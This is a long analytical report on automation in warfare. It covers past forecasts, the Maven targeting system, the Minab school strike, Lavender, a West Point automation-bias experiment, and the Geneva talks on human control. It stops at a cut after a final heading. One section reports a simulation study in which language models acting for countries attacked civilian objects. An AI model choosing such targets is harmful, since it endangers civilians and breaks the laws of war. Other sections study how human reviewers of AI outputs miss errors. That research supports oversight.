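The US Air Force ordered two models of robot jet into production in June 2026, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, to fly with crewed fighters. In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave general tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A in flight, and its software carried them out. But by late September the Air Force had received only two aircraft for its experiments with crewed jets. It wants more than 150 by 2030, at about $30 million each. That is roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, but still too expensive for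 the jets to be treated as disposable.

Rawlins added that the person directing the attack could just as easily be on the ground, kilometres away, so an army could carry it out instead of an air force. This describes the war in Ukraine better than his main version does. He expected change to be slow even when the technology worked, because no air force general of the 1990s would have paid for an aircraft designed not to need a pilot, and those generals would have to retire first. He expected the pressure to come from the need to complete the decision cycle before the enemy did, and did not mention jamming in this argument.

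Some later forecasts were bolder and have so far been less accurate. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, collects several. General Robert Cone suggested in 2014 that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. In 2017 the British intelligence analyst John Bassett predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. General Nick Carter, head of the British armed forces, said in late 2020 that a quarter of Britain's troops could be robots within a decade.

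According to the essay, such forecasts can partly fulfil themselves, because governments that expect robots may feel able to employ fewer people. After 2000, the British Army shrank by 32,650 soldiers, or 30 per cent, to 76,950, but it did not gain robots that could replace them.

### The forecasts side by side

The table covers forecasts about automated weapons and military decisions. The two American goals of 2000 are included because officials planned by them.

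| Date and forecaster | Claim | Target year | Outcome by then | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, Solandt | Robots might replace infantry in a third world war | None | Not applicable | People still make up the infantry |
| 1960, US Air Force study group | Machines alone will not do much military thinking before 1980 | 1980 | Right | Software drafts plans, and people take the main decisions |
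| 1964, RAND weapons panel | Battlefield computers, robot sentries and TV surveillance | By 1984 | Computers and cameras in use, but no robot sentries | All three exist, though sentry guns normally need a person's approval |
| 1964, RAND automation panel | Automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | People still did the planning | Common in business, but not in national planning |
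| 1968, Wheeler | Computers will enter weapons, policy and administration | None | Not applicable | Right |
| 1968, Thring | Engineers will solve object recognition | About 1978 | Wrong | Good on clear photographs, unreliable in combat |
| 1968, Thring | Robots will make human soldiers obsolete | "Within a very few years" | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1969, Westmoreland | An automated battlefield | 1979 | Faster fire, but people identified the targets | Drones watch much of the front in Ukraine, and people choose most targets |
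| 1969, US Army working group | No automatic intelligence system for 20 years | 1989 | Right | Software proposes targets, and people are meant to check them |
| About 1981, Forsberg | Nobody will fully automate a nuclear launch | None | Not applicable | Right so far |
| 1983, DARPA | Machines that scout, advise pilots and interpret a battle | About 1993 | Useful fleet planning, but no self-reliant scout | Drones navigate and recognise vehicles, but judge context poorly |
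| 1983, DARPA | Almost complete reliance on automation against nuclear missiles | None | Not applicable | Computers plan the interception, but people authorise American long-range interceptors |
| 1993, Kurzweil | Self-reliant weapons with machine vision | Several decades after 2000 | Not yet due | Early versions in use |
| 1996, Rawlins | A piloted aircraft directs a squadron of robot planes | 2016–2026 | Partly right: tested and ordered | The same |
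| 1996, Rawlins | Cheap and capable robot warriors | 2026–2046 | Period just beginning | Cheap attack drones, but few armed ground robots |
| 2000, US Congress (goal) | A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | Missed | Bombers still have crews |
| 2000, US Congress (goal) | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Missed | Still far off |
| 2014, Cone | Robots could replace a quarter of US troops | 2030 | Not yet due | Very unlikely |
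| 2017, Bassett | More combat robots than soldiers in the US military | 2025 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2020, Carter | A quarter of British troops could be robots | About 2030 | Not yet due | Very unlikely |

### Wrong in date and wrong in kind

Westmoreland's forecast of constant surveillance, Thring's of object recognition and DARPA's of a scout described roughly the right machine but expected it too early. The forecasters knew what the machine had to do but underestimated how hard perception was. In 1983 DARPA thought its land vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The $249 computer in the Russian drones can perform tens of trillions of simple operations a second. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a drone can still hit the wrong building even though cheap computers now have far more power than DARPA thought it needed.

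The forecasts that counted robot soldiers were wrong about the kind of machine armies would buy. Thring, Cone, Bassett and Carter all imagined a robot replacing a soldier, but the machines bought in large numbers are closer to ammunition, since each one flies once and explodes. If every disposable drone counts as a combat robot, Bassett's prediction fits Ukraine, which set out to build a million drones in 2024, much better than it fits the United States. But those drones did not replace a million soldiers, because people have to prepare, launch and usually steer them, and infantry still have to hold the ground.

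This difference also changes how accurate the machine has to be. Thring's robots had to be nearly perfect, but an army compares a drone with a shell, which also misses often and hits whoever is standing where it lands. A $249 computer that is right most of the time may look like an improvement. A cheap munition can enter service even if it makes many errors, as long as its owner does not suffer the consequences.

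Trust has developed unevenly for the same reason. One expert told UNN that they did not expect operators to disappear even in the medium term, because a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself might go wrong and threaten friendly troops or civilians. The drones most credibly reported to choose their own targets have mostly flown well beyond the front line, towards Russian supply routes or Ukrainian cities, where they are unlikely to hit the troops who launched them. In Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, the risk from a mistake fell on civilians.

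Enemy countermeasures defeated automation in Laos, where the North Vietnamese fooled the sensors, but encouraged it in Ukraine, because an operator whose radio was jammed could no longer contribute anything. Westmoreland, DARPA and Rawlins all expected the need for speed to remove people from the decision, and none of them paid much attention to the risk of losing communications. The 1962 novel "Fail-Safe" came closer to predicting this, with a plot in which jamming stops Colonel Grady from checking his orders.

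New camouflage and decoys still work against recognition software until its developers collect pictures of them and retrain it. CSIS reports that the software therefore needs continuous updates from the battlefield. The troops in DARPA's 1983 radar example had the same problem.

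## Targeting software and tests of the people who check it

A drone that finishes its attack alone removes the operator from the last few seconds. Targeting software is used earlier, sometimes days before a strike, and people still make the decision. But the software finds possible targets much faster than people used to, so people may give each one much less attention.

### From sensor data to a strike order

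The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, is the best-documented example. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir, an American data company, became the main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system from public demonstrations and Palantir's own documents. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University, Probasco (2024) explains how an Army corps used it. The table combines the two accounts.

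| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map | Choose which areas to watch |
| Detecting | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | Analysts confirm or reject the label |
| Developing the target | Brings together what other sources contain about the object and the place | Targeting staff judge whether it is a lawful target and how much it matters |
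| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel | A planner picks one |
| Approving | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses it |
| Striking | Sends the order and shows new pictures of the target | A crew fires, and analysts assess the damage |

Suppose a drone films a lorry with a long tube on its back. A program trained on labelled pictures marks it as a missile launcher, and an analyst looks at the video and agrees. The staff check what else is nearby, the software suggests a jet that could arrive in nine minutes, and a commander approves the strike. Buildings usually come instead from intelligence agencies' databases of known military sites, and planners can take a target from there even if no analyst has looked at a new picture of it for years.

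People check the target at several points, but this protects against errors only if they use different information. If an analyst, a targeting officer and a commander each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, fewer than one error in a hundred gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same wrong database entry, the second and third checks add almost nothing.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

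The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and was widely thought to be the most efficient in American history. Kahn and colleagues later described this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but Probasco compared the number of staff.

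Much of the saving came from clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Licklider found much the same when he timed himself in 1957. If software took over all the gathering, the same people could handle 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one. A hundredfold saving is larger than that, so unless Cukor's rough figure is wrong, people must also have spent less time on analysis, or software must have done some of it.

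None of these figures measures mistakes. Probasco was studying how the Army developed the software and did not report how often either cell chose a wrong target. A practice range also has no schools or markets that could be hit by mistake. In other tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts, so analysts had to check its labels. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but nearly all the evidence it gives is about speed.

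Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. If 20 people shared this work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With the 2,000 people in the older cell, each decision could have had two hours of one person's time. A single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

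### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 after a month. Senior officials said that Maven had identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. People familiar with a Pentagon review told Bloomberg that Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes before this attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

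CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Software can't explain the whole increase, because a force also needs enough aircraft and missiles within range to hit 1,000 targets in a day. If many of the targets were fixed sites, planners could also have prepared those targets well in advance by older methods.

The speed did not bring a quick victory, and nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success, a distinction that targeting systems do not address.

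### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. The school had its own website, and a wall had separated it from the base by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.

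NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, explains how the school stayed on the target list. In 2019 some American analysts noticed that the site had changed. A satellite picture from the year before had shown a football pitch and playground markings. The analysts recorded the change in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

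The Pentagon has investigated the strike but was still withholding its report in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for several months. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, who have not all blamed the same thing.

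Early accounts attributed the strike to outdated information. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

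In September, Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to AI, saying that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

In July, CNN's sources described a different failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This does not fit easily with Bloomberg's account, because staff who were waiting for a warning would presumably have noticed one. The alerts may have been in a different program, or senior officers may have set them aside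 before the staff using Maven became involved.

On this evidence, software did not choose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that humans made the final decisions on what to attack. The site had been in the database for years, and planners using paper maps could have made the same mistake. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven contributed by giving people a reason not to look for themselves. Researchers call this an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

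People who might have noticed the school had also lost their jobs. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's civilian-casualty team shrank from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

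The attackers largely created the shortage of time themselves. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and a building does not move, so they did not face the kind of deadline that an incoming missile imposes on a warship's crew. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to compare a new satellite picture of a site with an old one. Checking 1,000 sites would then take 20 analysts a little over four hours. The school's new wall, separate entrance and football pitch were all visible from above, so this check would have had a good chance of saving it.

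In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence in the strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, both at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Under these findings, the United States is responsible whether or not software contributed.

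### Two accounts of Lavender

Israel's Lavender system identifies people, rather than the objects and places that Maven mostly deals with. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, using interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.

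The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues write that Abraham's claim about seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They address the controversy only in a footnote, so it is not a full rebuttal. Both accounts are hard to check from outside because they rely heavily on people who cannot speak openly.

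The two accounts disagree about the length of the review, but commanders' choices matter in both. A person has to set the cut-off score for targets, and if commanders lower it to get more targets, they also get more people who only resemble militants. Abraham's sources said officers accepted the 10 per cent error rate. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

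A 20-second check that the target is a man would find hardly any of those errors, because most of the people wrongly marked as militants would be men too. A longer check would help only if the reviewer had other evidence, such as a recording of the man's voice or a report of where he worked. If reviewers took much longer than 20 seconds, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, the error rate could still have remained high because commanders had decided to tolerate it.

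### The West Point experiment

Outsiders cannot tell from war reports how often reviewers catch mistakes, because they don't know how many mistakes reached the reviewers. Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled the mistakes. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, using only people aged 25 or under who had been to university, to match the cadets.

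The participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds they did ten real ones, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In each round they first answered on their own. They then usually received advice, and could keep or change their answer.

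The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described that adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right. The picture always showed enough to check the advice in the five easier rounds, but sometimes hid one of the three features completely in the five harder ones.

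The main result is that in the easier rounds where an AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

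The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human. The public hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the description of the testing was unrelated to the quality of the advice, so the cadets were trusting the description, which is reasonable only if it is honest and the tests resemble the war. Air Force Times mentions an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time but assigned its answers 90 per cent confidence.

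The comparison with the public has a weakness. In the practice rounds the public got 52 per cent right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to follow advice, so it may be unfair to call this bias. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the difference remained, which answers part of the objection. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and the cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they could see it was bad.

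The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably far too high. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The study counts 229 rejections, which would mean the cadets turned down almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. They usually knew the answer already, so most of these "rejections" were probably cases in which the advice agreed with them and they had nothing to change.

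The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice with only seconds to look, so a short review can catch errors when the evidence is in front of the reviewer. But they had committed to an answer before the advice arrived. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and the label first, then has to decide whether to disagree. Noticing that advice contradicts one's own opinion is much easier than forming an independent opinion after reading the advice.

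Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not test errors of omission, because the cadets never had to notice a problem that the adviser had failed to mention. Bloomberg's sources described this kind of failure at Minab. The cadets also worked alone, on a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. Nobody pressed them to finish a target list, and no standing procedure required them to accept the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing experienced officers and whole teams next.

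### Machine-written battle plans

A plan proposed by software is harder to review than a label, because it can fail in many more ways. In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of trials called DASH, in which officers and programs worked on the same kinds of battle-management problem. In September of that year, Major General Robert Claude said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while officers had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. This made the software about 400 times faster per plan. Claude added that not all of the software's plans were workable.

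The Air Force later reported that programs from two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with an error rate similar to that of people. In a third trial, it rated 97 per cent of the best program's plans as valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people made without such help, which took them about 19 minutes. Comparing the best program with ordinary human performance gives the machine an advantage, and plans that look valid in a trial have not been tested against an enemy. Even so, the software had evidently improved a great deal on the faults that Claude described.

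Reviewing 6,000 plans at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours, so officers will look only at the few that the software ranks highest. They can reject all of these, but the ranking has already removed nearly every alternative, including some they might have preferred. A commander who asks for three plans instead of 300 gives up very little and has time to read all three.

The Air Force trials tested whether plans would work, while *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the University of Oxford, tested whether language models would choose lawful targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 making decisions for the countries involved. He counted how often each model attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and scored the attacks by the civilian casualties they would likely cause.

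| | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilian targets attacked per simulation | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Average casualty score | 17.6 | 28.4 |

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Because the models differ, changing the one inside a military planning tool could change the kind of target the tool recommends while the screen looks the same. Maven's language functions have relied on Anthropic's Claude, which was not one of the three. The Pentagon has been trying to replace Claude since a dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

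The average casualty score also rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the later ones. An officer who reviews each recommendation by comparing it with the previous one may find every step acceptable, and by the end approve an attack that would have seemed shocking at the start.

These results don't show what a military system would do. Drinkall used ordinary commercial versions of the models, all since overtaken by newer ones, and made them act for whole countries instead of advising an officer. Nobody reviewed their choices, so the study cannot show how many of the unlawful attacks a person would have stopped. A reviewer might easily catch an attack on something obviously civilian, but would find it harder if the model described a power station as a military supply line, because the reviewer would need to know what else the station supplied.

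### What a short review can catch

A short review works best when a mistake is visible in the material under review, as it could be with the aircraft pictures or an obviously unlawful plan. The Minab database entry was consistent, so an officer could have studied it for an hour and found nothing wrong. Only a newer picture or the school's website would have contradicted it. NORAD's officers, by contrast, had a second source to check their false alarms against.

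Reviewers also pay less attention as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its reviewers, who are used to mistakes, catch 80 per cent of them. Uncaught errors then make up 2 per cent of its proposals. If a better program is wrong 3 per cent of the time but its reviewers relax and catch only 30 per cent of the errors, the figure is 2.1 per cent. The process is no safer, and if the better program also produces ten times as many targets, about ten times as many mistakes will get through.

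The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong half the time, so the experiment could not reproduce this effect. An armed force could measure it by putting known errors into its analysts' daily work and counting how many they find. Airport security services already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting errors would also give the analysts a reason to keep looking.

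Most of the remedies proposed since Minab have involved more software. Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. These comparisons would probably be more useful, because a public map is a separate source and could show a school that the military database lacks. A person would still have to read the warning and have the time and authority to take the target off the list. If CNN's sources are right, warnings about old intelligence existed before the attack on Minab, and officials bypassed them to save time.

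## Rules that would require a human decision

The laws of war already required the planners of the Minab strike to check what they were attacking, but no rule specified how long they should spend on it. Most rules on human control of weapons, adopted or proposed, have the same gap. One way to test such a rule is to ask whether an officer who approves each strike after looking at the screen for one second would comply with it.

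### What the law already demands

Attackers' three main duties are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out what these duties require of people planning an attack. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the treaty, although the United States accepts many of the same duties.

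The time these duties take depends on the target. Distinction takes almost no time when the object is a missile skimming the sea, but a soldier watching a man with a rifle may need a minute to see whether he is surrendering. Proportionality is slower because it compares two unlike things, expected harm to civilians and expected military advantage, and no sensor can measure military advantage. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the day before an offensive and nothing a week later, so whoever makes the comparison must know the commander's plans. Taking precautions can mean waiting for a new photograph or for a market to close.

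Officers can do much of this work before they switch a weapon on, but not always all of it. Norway's delegate made this point at expert talks in Geneva in September 2026, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway interprets Article 57's requirement of "constant care" to mean that people must reassess an attack as circumstances change.

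The American delegate said at the same talks that the amount of assessment an attacker can do depends on the time available. This is a fair reading of "feasible", but it means that the duty demands less of an attacker who has less time. The warship crew in the earlier example had only 13 seconds, whereas the planners of the Minab strike had no such deadline. A one-second approval can therefore be lawful on the ship, if officers have decided beforehand what the system may shoot at, but unlawful against a building that could still be attacked the next day. A court would consider what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, not just how long the approval took.

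### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is just as flexible. It does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon and need not involve manual control.

The directive does require an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask the operator again. This should prevent a drone from searching for targets for days on one order, but it doesn't give the operator a set amount of time to answer.

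The deputy secretary of defence can waive the directive's reviews of autonomous weapons if the military need is urgent. A weapon that cannot attack without a person's approval does not need these reviews, however quickly that person approves, so developers could avoid them by designing a weapon for one-second approvals. The directive still requires such a weapon to allow an appropriate level of judgment. A critic could argue that one second is too short for that, but the directive sets no minimum time.

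On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump's memo as calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording mainly requires obedience, so a weapon that attacks the instant it receives an order would satisfy it. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the memo also replaced the previous administration's national security policy on AI and called for reliable, controllable systems.

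According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries may require American forces "to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI, but does not supply them. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That would be true even if the person took only one second to approve each decision, and even if the Pentagon left people out of every decision it did not consider critical.

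### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude model, tried to set a firmer limit by contract. It wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth also tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

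The two sides could have had this dispute even if they had agreed about the law. A fully autonomous weapon can be lawful, so a contract that permits every lawful use permits some of these weapons. One reasonable argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But under Hegseth's terms the Pentagon would also judge whether its own uses were lawful, and a supplier with doubts could do nothing about them.

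Anthropic's condition would have restricted the Pentagon less than the quarrel over it suggests. A weapon that waits for a person's approval is not fully autonomous, so the condition would probably have been met even if a person approved each strike in one second. It would not have affected targeting software such as Maven, as long as people approved the strikes. A contract covers only one supplier, so the Pentagon could turn to another company that did not ask for such a promise.

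### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many governments want to add one on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press, but could not get consensus. Instead, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though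 the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

Counts of the states that support binding rules vary with the source and what it measures. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Khaama Press put the number at around 100 in November. A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a call to negotiate an instrument. Such a vote needs only a majority to pass and does not commit any state to a treaty.

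The table gives the main positions. The reasons for them come mostly from the September transcripts, including the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and from the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Party | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes a binding treaty | Existing law is enough, and people cannot always intervene once a weapon is operating |
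| Russia | Opposes new bans or restrictions, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control | Existing law fully applies, and autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war |
| Israel | Opposes binding rules and any requirement for a human decision on each use | Existing law is enough, and people can exercise judgment beforehand through design, planning and limits on the mission |
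| About 100 states | Want binding rules soon | Without them, states will interpret the law differently, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a war crime |
| Red Cross | Wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest | Such weapons could kill civilians or surrendering soldiers, and could spread to police forces and armed groups |

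The American, Russian and Israeli argument has some strength, because the existing duties apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented. But states disagreed about what those duties require at the September talks. Israel's delegate said that the law does not require a human to determine that an attack is lawful, while Norway's said that humans must interpret the law and apply it to the facts. The Red Cross took the middle position that people need not control the weapon directly but must control its effects in each attack. Citing existing law does not settle what an officer has to do if governments disagree this much about what it demands.

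Ukraine, which has more recent experience of autonomous weapons than almost any other country, supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. The site, citing *The Guardian*, also reports that Russia obstructed tougher restrictions by dragging out the talks.

### The wording on human control

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an experts' draft from December, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful. To ensure this, it said, states should limit the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that it can be deactivated "in a timely manner" or can disable itself. The draft separately called on states to reduce automation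 bias as far as possible.

The draft limited how long a weapon could operate but set no minimum time for a person to decide. Its clause on automation bias came closest to requiring one, since an officer who must give approval in one second has little choice but to trust the machine. But a state could claim to have met that clause by giving its officers a training course.

The experts weakened parts of the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that the experts did not publish the document when they adopted it. The chair, Robert in den Bosch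 of the Netherlands, later summarised its main elements for the review conference's preparatory committee and did not include time to decide. A few hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

The United States objected even to the words "in a timely manner", arguing that the law does not "abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". It suggested that, where feasible, states should deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose and take measures to allow an attack to be redirected, suspended or cancelled. If a bus pulled up beside a targeted lorry, being able to redirect or stop the attack would help the people nearby, but only if the operator still had a working link to the drone.

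Ireland's proposal went furthest to let people change their minds, requiring that they keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the proposal did not mean constant control. If the law requires a person to make a judgment at a certain moment, the person must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then.

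Norway's reading answers most of Singapore's objection. A crew that has decided beforehand to shoot down anything approaching fast and low over the sea may have no judgment left to make in the last ten seconds. A drone searching a city for an hour is different, because a street can fill with people in that time. Finland's objection is harder to answer, since no rule can let an operator recall a missile that is already out of reach. But that does not justify giving up the ability to recall it earlier than necessary.

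Pakistan's delegate pointed out that a commander may take great care before activating a weapon and then have no means of stopping it. This commander would comply with a rule that demands only care, but a rule that demands the capacity to act would also require a weapon that people can stop. Neither rule would prohibit the officer's one-second approval if the officer had a stop button but no time to find a reason to press it.

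Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross also wanted to restore a limit on the number of attacks, which the chair had removed from the list. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway suggested requiring a new authorisation after a weapon had made a certain number of attacks. If the limit were five, an officer would have to authorise a group of drones 20 times for it to attack 100 targets, which would limit the damage from any single mistaken order. But if each authorisation took one second, the officer would spend only 20 seconds authorising all 100 attacks.

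### Who would escape the rules

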